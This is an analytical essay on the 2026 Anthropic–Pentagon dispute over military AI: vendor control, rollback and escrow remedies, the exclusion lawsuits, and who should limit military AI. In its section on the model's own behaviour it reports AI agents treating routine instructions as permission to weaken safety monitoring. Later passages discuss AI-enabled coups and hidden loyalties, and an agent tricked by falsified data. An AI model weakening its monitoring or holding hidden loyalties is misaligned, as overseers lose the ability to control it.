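On March 7, 2025, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency suspended Ukraine's access to a government portal that distributes commercial satellite images, after the Trump administration decided to pause support. Maxar, the main company whose images the portal carries, confirmed the suspension and attributed it to the government. The US resumed intelligence sharing after talks with Ukraine on March 11. A promise from Maxar never to interfere would not have prevented the suspension, because the government made the decision. Similarly, in February 2026, several American civilian agencies blocked Claude within hours of Trump's order.

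In each of these cases, the supplier or the government could withdraw the service because it operated the satellites, servers or portal. None involved a model running on the customer's own computers, so they are better evidence about the risks of a cloud model, such as the one OpenAI supplies, than about Claude on a classified network.

### Technical remedies and what they cost

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* says that before a government deploys AI for a critical mission, it should make sure it can stop the system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and keep working if its relationship with the vendor fails. The list is sensible, but each of these powers adds expense or reduces performance.

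When the military freezes a version, it keeps the model it has tested and accepts a replacement only when it chooses. This is easy on a classified network, where a model stays the same until someone replaces it. In a supplier's cloud, the military has to pay for the servers that keep the old model running. A frozen model also keeps its mistakes. If testers discover that it misreads a certain kind of map, the problem remains until the military accepts a new version or builds a workaround.

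For rollback, the military keeps the previous version ready in case the new one fails. Storing it is cheap, because a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary drive. The expense comes from keeping the old version usable while the systems around it change. If engineers have changed the map feed or the planning software, the old model may no longer work with them, so someone has to keep testing both versions. Rollback also brings back any fault the new version had fixed.

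A stored copy of the model protects the military if the supplier goes bankrupt, changes owner or withdraws. The parties can put it on military servers or leave it with a third party that releases it under agreed conditions. To run it, the military needs specialised chips, the supplier's supporting software and engineers who understand both, and it must pay for them even in years when nothing goes wrong. A copy that nobody has started since delivery may fail when a headquarters needs it. A yearly exercise with the supplier disconnected would expose such problems. Each extra copy also gives an enemy another chance to steal the weights, which is one reason developers are reluctant to hand them over.

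Using several suppliers spreads the risk, provided the military can switch between them. Claude was so deeply embedded through contractors such as Palantir that removing it could take months, according to a Defense One report cited by Fortune (2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the military's uses of it. A replacement has to be tested on each task, and staff have to learn where it fails. A reserve model that nobody uses provides little protection, but keeping one in regular use means paying for two systems. Two models in the same cloud will also go down together if the host fails. Toh and Mullins warn that in some cases the military already depends so heavily on a single vendor that it has little freedom to move to a better or more secure platform.

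The most ambitious remedy is for the government to build more of its own AI. Toh and Mullins want it to regain the ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of the infrastructure, especially the data systems that feed the models. They do not propose that it stop buying commercial technology, and they accept that it would have to bear inefficiencies and upfront costs. They are right to emphasize data, because a military that owns its data and the connections to it can replace a model much more easily than one whose data sits inside a vendor's platform.

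To train a model from scratch that could compete with the best commercial ones, the government would have to buy huge amounts of computing power and hire researchers whom private companies can pay much more. If the model lagged behind, commanders might prefer the commercial product. Adapting an open-weight model is cheaper, but any hidden behaviour from the original training could remain, and the military would have no supplier to call when it found a fault.

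The right combination of precautions depends on the task. A headquarters that uses a model to summarize news reports can tolerate a day without it and probably needs only a second account. For software that helps direct air defense, a tested copy on military computers and regular exercises without the supplier are justified. The military should also keep a way of doing the work without any model, since a shared network or power failure could stop every model.

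### The model's own behaviour

Even if the military owned every computer and the supplier kept every promise, the model could still do something that neither of them wanted. A non-interference clause can forbid the supplier's managers and engineers to change the model in secret, but it doesn't ensure that the model will correctly handle situations nobody thought to test.

The danger grows when a model can take actions as well as answer questions. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. If a military installed such an agent on its own network, the supplier could no longer switch it off, and the military would need to make sure that its own staff still could.

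## Legal remedies and government powers when a supplier and the military disagree

A supplier and its military customer can disagree about what a contract allows, no matter who controls the computers. The supplier's legal remedies are slow and usually bring money at best. The US government can act faster by ending the contract at will, excluding the supplier on security grounds, or possibly compelling it to keep supplying. In 2026 the Pentagon used or threatened to use all three powers against Anthropic, and the two courts that reviewed the exclusion reached opposite conclusions.

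### When the military breaks a term

Suppose a contract bars the military from using a model to direct autonomous weapons, and the supplier learns that a unit has done so. Under a standard procurement contract, the supplier usually must keep working while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. The claim goes first to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. If the officer rejects it, the supplier has 90 days to appeal to a specialist board or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

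A supplier that wins its claim may gain little. Contract damages compensate for financial loss, and the government may have paid every invoice on time, so the supplier would have to show that the misuse caused it some other loss, such as customers who left in protest. Neither the board nor the court would ordinarily order the unit to stop the misuse. Tillipman describes this kind of enforcement as "primarily reactive, not preventive".

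The Act doesn't cover Other Transaction agreements, so the remedies under them depend on the terms the parties agreed to. The parties can copy the standard process, choose arbitration, or send disputes to senior officials on both sides. A developer with enough bargaining power might once have obtained a right to suspend the service, but NSPM-11 now directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system the agencies depend on.

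A developer whose model reaches the military through an integrator may have no direct claim against the government. A subcontractor ordinarily can't bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, because its contract is with the prime contractor, so it has to persuade the prime contractor to bring one. If a unit had misused Claude inside Maven, Anthropic would have had to ask Palantir to make a claim against Palantir's own customer over a restriction Palantir didn't write. Anthropic might instead have had a claim against Palantir, but only if their agreement made Palantir responsible for enforcing the usage policy.

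The supplier's remaining option is to withdraw its technology, but withdrawal comes after the misuse and may not be possible in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become very dependent on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

### Termination and exclusion

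If the supplier breaks a term, the government can withhold payment or terminate the contract for default. It can also terminate without a breach, which is called termination for convenience. It then pays for completed work and reasonable winding-up costs, but not the profits the supplier expected from the rest of the contract. To recover more, the supplier generally has to prove that the government acted in bad faith or abused its discretion, which is difficult.

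Termination ends only the government's own contract with the company. The company can still bid on other contracts, and its model can still reach the government inside an integrator's product. The government usually keeps a contractor out through debarment, which applies across the executive branch and generally lasts no more than three years. Officials use debarment against companies that have committed fraud or performed badly, so refusing a proposed contract term would be an unusual reason for it. They must also give the company notice and a chance to respond.

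Two statutes let the government exclude a supplier on security grounds without debarment. Their wording is similar, but the differences decided much of the Anthropic litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on defense purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
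| What the official must find in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court, as Anthropic did | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

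Neither Section 3252 nor Section 4713 creates a general blacklist. Section 3252 covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that it does not let the defense secretary exclude a company from other agencies, or make contractors drop the company from unrelated work. The secretary must also send Congress a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered. Section 4713 lets an agency refuse a supplier's products and bar contractors from using that supplier on the agency's work. The agency can therefore exclude a model built into an integrator's product, which it cannot do by terminating the supplier's contract.

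### Compelling a company to supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defense and put that work ahead of work for other customers. Willfully disobeying such an order is a crime. Presidents have used the law many times for physical goods and industrial capacity, but no court has decided whether it could force a developer to supply an AI model without the developer's use restrictions.

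The government would argue that it was ordering an existing product, since Claude already ran on its networks, and that a private usage policy can't override a defense order. The developer could cite two grounds for refusal in the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders. A company may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, which arguably include its usage policy. It may also refuse orders for things it doesn't supply, and a model retrained to accept requests that the current one refuses might be such a thing.

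The second answer is stronger for trained refusals than for contract terms. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was purely contractual, so a court could override it without changing the software. To remove a trained refusal, the government would have to compel the company's engineers to build something new, and then trust what they built even if it doubted their loyalty.

### From the $200 million agreement to the ultimatum

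Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an Other Transaction for a prototype, which allowed the government to spend up to $200 million but did not oblige it to spend that much. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when Anthropic's terms already included both disputed restrictions. The Pentagon's records contain no mention of a supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

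The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every use restriction, and the company agreed to drop most of them but kept its two bans. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

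On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. According to Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the model being insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

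The California court later found these two threats hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. They are not strictly contradictory, because a military can need a supplier it distrusts. But if the military feared that Anthropic would tamper with its models, forcing the company to keep delivering them would have been a strange remedy.

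Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

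Michael wrote the four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On March 4, Anthropic received a letter that excluded it immediately and permanently and gave it 30 days to appeal. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates the order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit dates it to March 6. The deadline was therefore September 1 or 2.

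### Two lawsuits and a split result

Hegseth had relied on both exclusion statutes, so on March 9 Anthropic filed two cases. It challenged the section 3252 designation and the presidential order in California, and the section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit.

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, an order that suspends a disputed measure while the case continues. It restored the situation that existed before the two announcements, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

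On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other exclusion but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of how the department obtains AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That overstated the result, because the judges had not yet decided whether the exclusion was legal.

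The combined effect was that civilian agencies could use Claude again, and contractors could use it for work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon could still cancel its contracts with Anthropic, remove Claude from its systems and keep its contractors from using the model on defense work. Although Anthropic had won an injunction, it remained shut out of the defense market, which was the subject of the dispute.

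Parts of the government kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration at the White House. According to news reports cited by the California court, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model.

The two Trump-appointed judges on the Washington panel, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted at the May 19 hearing that they could second-guess Hegseth's judgment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026) in the legal news service MLex.

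### The August ruling for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims against the officials and agencies that had taken final action. Her ruling is one of the strongest statements of the company's case.

Anthropic's main constitutional claim was retaliation. To win, the company had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

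Much of the evidence came from the government's own documents. Michael's memorandum says the risk increased when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology". The restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk.

The government's best answer was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, but officials acted only after the company refused the contract term, so the refusal must have been the cause. Lin rejected this partly because the government had said in another filing that it feared a secret change to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which implied that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by signing. The government could reply that the refusal had revealed the company's attitude, and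 that a signature obtained under pressure would no longer have reassured anyone. That position is coherent, but it makes the contract term much less important than Hegseth had claimed.

Lin also decided that section 3252 didn't apply. The statute concerns an adversary who might subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its position openly, in negotiations and in public. She reasoned that the statute would place no real limit on the secretary if a supplier could become an adversary by asking questions and insisting on contract terms.

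The department had also skipped steps that the law required:

- Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record shows no sign that anyone considered them.
- His notices to Congress left out the required discussion of those measures.
- Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the risk assessment that departmental rules assign to the under secretary for intelligence.

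These failures mattered because considering lesser measures would have required an official to explain why the department couldn't simply let Anthropic leave, as Amodei had offered. An assessor from outside the negotiations might also have asked how the company could disable a model it had no access to. In court, the government abandoned its claim that the company could do so.

Lin's ruling on the right to a hearing relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Under that decision, the government must notify a company before labelling it, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. Anthropic had no such chance to respond, and Lin saw no emergency, because the department's stated worry by then was about future versions of Claude and the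 department decided when to install them.

The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. His lawyers argued that the post announcing the ban therefore had no legal effect, but Judge Lin thought contractors would naturally take the defense secretary at his word. She also ruled against the Pentagon and eight other agencies for acting on the announcements, and refused to delay her permanent injunction by a week.

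Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products, holding that the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to do so. Another president might therefore issue a similar order for better reasons and in calmer language.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, criticized the decision the next day. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that courts may review national security claims but argues that Lin gave too little weight to operational uncertainty. An officer planning a mission needs to know that the software will work, and a supplier that reserves control over some lawful uses makes that harder to know. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid that supplier's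 customers from doing unrelated business with it.

### The September ruling for the government

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented.

The majority relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law, under which any person can pose a risk, including by manipulating a product so as to "deny" its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so the risk depended on Anthropic's conduct.

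The practical argument for this reading is that if a model refuses to analyse an air base in the middle of an operation, the officer has the same problem whether a saboteur or a conscientious engineer caused the refusal. The D.C. Circuit pointed to tasks that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped, and to a dispute over whether the contract terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas military operation. That dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. A government lawyer could add that Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and chose a different word in 2018.

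Henderson used the same methods of interpretation but reached the opposite result. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. The surrounding words support her reading. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" come just before "otherwise manipulate", and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those listed. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

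The disagreement also matters for suppliers other than Anthropic. Henderson warned that any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable would now meet the definition. OpenAI's safety stack seems to fit it better than Claude Gov did, because OpenAI runs filters that can block a military user's request as it arrives. The law doesn't require the secretary to exclude anyone, and he would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But if judges defer heavily to him on those findings too, a supplier's protection depends mostly on staying on good terms with the department. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, has similarly complained about the uncertainty for contractors.

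On the constitutional claims, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its support of AI regulation. It also found the procedure fair because the department had notified the company promptly, given its reasons and then allowed it to contest the decision. The 2018 law expressly permits later notice in urgent cases. The claim that this case was urgent is harder to accept, because the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

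On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In the petition, Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the majority's decision conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent.

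On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the panel's division and the conflict with California make a rehearing plausible. Neither a decision on the petition nor a settlement appears to have become public by December 9. The panel delayed the formal effect of its September judgment, but this did not restore Claude to the Pentagon, because the exclusion had stayed in force throughout.

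### What the courts did and did not decide

The two rulings conflict more on the Constitution than on the statutes. Congress worded the two laws differently, so a company could pose a risk under one and not the other. But Lin and the Washington majority disagreed about why the secretary acted, even though both examined his treatment of the same company over the same few days.

Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for the broadest measures. A refused contract term might explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, but it hardly explains why the Treasury or the federal personnel office had to stop using it, or why a company that supplies boots to the military should. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion, which the refusal more plausibly explains. Even there, Michael's complaint about the press is hard to dismiss as evidence of retaliation.

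The courts also disagreed about how much to trust the department. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility. Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on national security, but found very few facts to support their prediction. At her hearing in July, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

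No court decided who may set limits on military AI. *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a posted copy of Lin's March decision, describes the two sides' positions as part of "an important public debate", but the case did not require her to settle it. She repeatedly confirmed that the department could choose another vendor, and she did not order it to accept Anthropic's restrictions. The D.C. Circuit did not order Anthropic to drop them. Neither court ruled on whether the two banned uses would be lawful or wise. No court tested the Defense Production Act either, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it.

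A developer can still refuse to sell without restrictions, and the Pentagon can still reject those terms. The remaining dispute is over how much the government may do to a company after the two fail to agree.

### What it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon reportedly used Claude in the Iran campaign, which began the day after Trump's order to stop using the model. The order allowed this because it gave the department six months to phase Claude out. For half a year, the department kept Claude in its targeting software while telling two courts that it could not trust the model's maker. The continued use shows that an order to stop using a system can achieve little in the short term when planners already depend on it.

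The planned withdrawal can be defended as safer than a sudden one, because removing Claude overnight could have endangered an operation under way, and the installed version could not change by itself. But the same facts weaken the case for acting without notice. If the installed model was safe enough to use during six months of war, the department could have spent two weeks of that time hearing Anthropic's reply.

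The department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven. The BBC reported this on October 5, just over seven months after Trump's order and about a month after the official deadline, though the department may have stopped using Claude some time earlier. The statement doesn't establish that Claude's replacements work as well, and Toh and Mullins still considered this unclear in late October.

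Replacing a model can take months because staff must adapt and test the new one for each task. If a headquarters used one model for 40 tasks, and a team needed three weeks for each, five teams working at once would need 24 weeks, or 168 days. If they had already tested a second model on half the tasks, they would need 12 weeks. Hiring more teams would also help, but only if people with the right clearances were available.

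The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published what the change cost. The change also affected companies that had no part in the dispute. Trade associations told the California court about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members who had to re-engineer products they had built with Claude. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its nonmilitary work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

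Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government answered that the company had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what would have happened without it. The estimate is still a litigant's own forecast, and nobody has been able to check it against events.

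Both sides would have been better off if they had agreed in advance how to end the contract. A contract can require the supplier to keep the current version of the model available for a fixed period after either side gives notice, at a stated price and under the existing use restrictions. It can also require the integrator to list every system that contains the model, so that officials don't have to search for it, and name the people who will help with the transfer. Anthropic had offered such help before the ultimatum, and Trump and Hegseth demanded it afterwards. If the July 2025 agreement had included these terms, the department could have ended it by giving notice.

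## Who should set the limits: commanders, companies, legislatures or the law built into the model

The courts in the Anthropic cases did not decide who should set limits on military AI. Hegseth and Michael want elected leaders and the commanders under them to set them. Amodei thinks a company may decline to supply uses it considers unsafe or wrong, while Tillipman and Nguyen would leave the matter to public law. Some legal scholars also want the model to refuse clearly illegal orders. These views overlap more than the February 2026 quarrel suggested. Michael and Amodei both give Congress a leading role, so they mostly disagree about who decides until it acts.

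### Elected leaders and commanders

Michael made the democratic argument to reporters in February. Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies turn them into regulations, and everyone else complies. If a company adds its own rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed", it takes decisions away from people whom voters can remove. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) also reports that he wanted safeguards, provided they were "tuned for military applications". His example was a swarm of drones approaching a base faster than people can react. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he said "that's on us" if the military used AI unlawfully.

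Michael's argument relies on Congress, but Congress has passed few laws specifically on military AI. The rules on autonomous weapons that he cited are the department's own, and Hegseth can rewrite them. A company's extra terms therefore mostly cover matters that the executive would otherwise decide alone. Voters can punish a president for misusing AI, but only if they learn of the misuse, and only at the next election, when they will also be weighing every other issue. When CBS asked why the department wouldn't put Anthropic's two limits in writing, Michael replied that law and policy already barred both uses, and added, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

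A defender of the department could answer that institutions justify this trust. Military lawyers review operations, inspectors general investigate complaints, courts-martial try soldiers, and congressional committees can summon officials. A software company has nothing comparable. This reply is good as long as the institutions work, but the Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-protection staff before the strike on the school at Minab.

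In his commentary with Nguyen, Horowitz endorses the design that Hegseth and Michael defend, a human chain of command that runs from the American people through the president to the soldier. He notes that experts from both parties have argued for it for years. But he thinks accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he doubts that this White House does. He wants Congress to keep watching closely.

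### Companies that decline some uses

Amodei gave two reasons for Anthropic's limits in a CBS interview in late February, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. The first was that a private company can choose what to sell, and a government that dislikes the terms can use another contractor. The second was that developers can judge what their models do reliably and what they don't. He said Anthropic accepted 98 or 99% of the uses the department wanted, and that as far as he knew nobody in the field had run into the two exceptions.

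The interviewer objected that Boeing doesn't tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei answered that aircraft have been around long enough for generals to understand them, whereas AI changes too quickly for that. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy pilot, shares some of his worry. She told the Associated Press she wasn't sure whether the military "truly understands the limitations" (Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

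Amodei's two reasons don't support the same restrictions. A company's knowledge of how often its model fails is relevant to autonomous weapons, but it gives the company no special authority over mass surveillance, where the model might work extremely well and the objection is moral. For surveillance, Amodei has to rely on the freedom not to sell. Even for weapons, superior knowledge supports a warning more than a ban. Anthropic could hand over its failure data and let the department decide, as a manufacturer tells pilots how much stress a wing can take. Amodei could reply that a warning would achieve little, because Hegseth had already declared in his January memo that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

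Many employees of Anthropic's competitors agreed with Amodei. In an open letter, Google and OpenAI staff asked their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the same two uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). The letter had nearly 900 signatures by March 10 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). More than 30 employees, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief warning that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved "more deliberation than they got".

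None of these people answers to voters either. When Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, Amodei said, "No one. Honestly, no one," and called himself "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions (Fortune, 2025). Nolan quotes Altman as saying it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

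The best reply is that a person needs a mandate to impose rules on others but not to decline to take part. That is convincing when the buyer can go elsewhere. It was less convincing in February 2026, when Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems, because a refusal by the only supplier works much like a rule. A further objection is Michael's fear that a refusal in mid-operation could endanger troops (Fortune, 2026). At a hearing, Senator Mark Kelly asked Michael how, if the danger was real, the department could leave Claude with troops in combat "one second longer" (Office of Senator Mark Kelly).

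### Legislatures and courts

Tillipman thinks the argument between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley misses the main problem, which is that contracts were not designed to provide the public deliberation and durability of a statute, and they bind only the parties who sign them. Her example is OpenAI's March amendment, which followed a public backlash rather than a formal legal review. The administration is also removing many standard procurement rules, so the terms the parties negotiate matter more. She wants Congress and the courts to decide what the limits should be.

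Nguyen, Horowitz's co-author, also thinks Congress should set the limits. He would have it write the revised weapons rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, and fund independent testing. Several bills already cover some of this. Good Morning America (2026) describes one from Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan on autonomous weapons, surveillance and nuclear launch. A statute would apply to every supplier's model and to any the government built itself. It would also be public and stay in force when the defense secretary changed.

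The obvious difficulty with relying on Congress is its speed. "Congress is slow, and these days it's slower than usual," Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, said at the launch of a survey of national security professionals. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports his advice to look for what officials can do with the powers they already have. Amodei's interviewer went further, saying that if AI keeps improving at its present pace, Congress will never catch up. Amodei answered that Congress needs to catch up only once, because there are few important issues.

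He is probably right about surveillance. A law requiring an agency to get a warrant before buying Americans' location records would work as well for next year's models as for this year's. A law on how reliable a weapon must be would become outdated sooner. Congress could address that by specifying who must certify the weapon and letting experts choose the tests.

Lawmakers also often lack the information they need. According to Toh and Ayoub, Congress frequently can't see which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting or how well they work. Courts have a similar problem, because they can hear a case only if someone with a real injury sues. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't show that they would be monitored. A secret use of AI could escape review for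 the same reason unless the law requires the government to disclose it.

While Congress deliberates, an any-lawful-use clause leaves the decision to the executive, and a use restriction leaves it to the company. Each side can therefore sincerely call for legislation and still benefit from the delay.

### A model that refuses unlawful orders

Some of the delay would matter less if the model applied existing law by itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to act illegally, even on instruction. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would do anything for the person they serve. Programmers wouldn't need to translate statutes into code, since current models can read and reason about legal texts. The proposal's core would be constitutional and criminal law.

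O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, start from a question in a Supreme Court dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor about a president who orders SEAL Team Six, a Navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. The commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but an AI agent has no fear of prison. Because the law imposes duties only on persons, they would make AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but not necessarily any rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in a critical evaluation of the idea, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this status to that of Spain's entities without legal personality. Congress could enforce the requirement by funding government AI agents only if the agency proved that they follow the law.

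Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* why who sets the limits might matter even in an established democracy. They point out that even dictators today need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that outperformed the best human experts could replace these people. The report identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal only to an institution's leader, hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access by a few people to the most powerful systems. Amodei worried similarly about one person controlling ten million drones, and asked "who is holding the button and who can say no". Salon (2026) quotes the related view that constitutional protections in the military depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders".

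It is uncertain how many soldiers would disobey. UMass Amherst describes a survey of 750 veterans and active-duty personnel that included a hypothetical order to take part in a nuclear bombing of a civilian city. Of those who answered, 44% would comply, 42% would refuse, and 14% chose "other". People often behave differently under real orders, but these figures suggest why it matters that an operation needs many people. Suppose it needs ten, and each has a 58% chance of complying, which counts everyone who chose "other" as obedient. If they decided independently, the chance that all ten complied would be about 0.4%. Soldiers in a unit influence each other, so the real chance would be higher. But ten copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so a single flaw in training could make all ten comply.

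The same uniformity makes a wrong refusal dangerous, because every copy of the model will make the same mistake. Suppose a platoon is under fire from a hospital and asks an AI agent to direct a strike. Hospitals have special protection but can lose it, usually after a warning, if fighters attack from them. If the agent has only a database entry labelling the building a hospital, it may refuse a lawful request. An enemy could exploit this by feeding the agent false data that marks a column of tanks as ambulances. Deciding whether a strike is proportionate is even harder, because it depends on military judgments that are often missing from the data.

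Supporters can limit the danger by requiring no more of an agent than the law requires of a soldier, who must refuse a plainly illegal order but isn't expected to settle doubtful cases under fire. An agent could refuse to shoot people who have surrendered or to help arrest legislators. It could refer uncertain cases to a military lawyer and follow the officer's order in the meantime. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open how strictly an agent should follow unclear law. They feel most strongly about domestic powers such as surveillance, prosecution and prison, where there's usually time to ask a judge. Their case for refusal is therefore much stronger for the search of 200,000 phone records than for the strike on the hospital.

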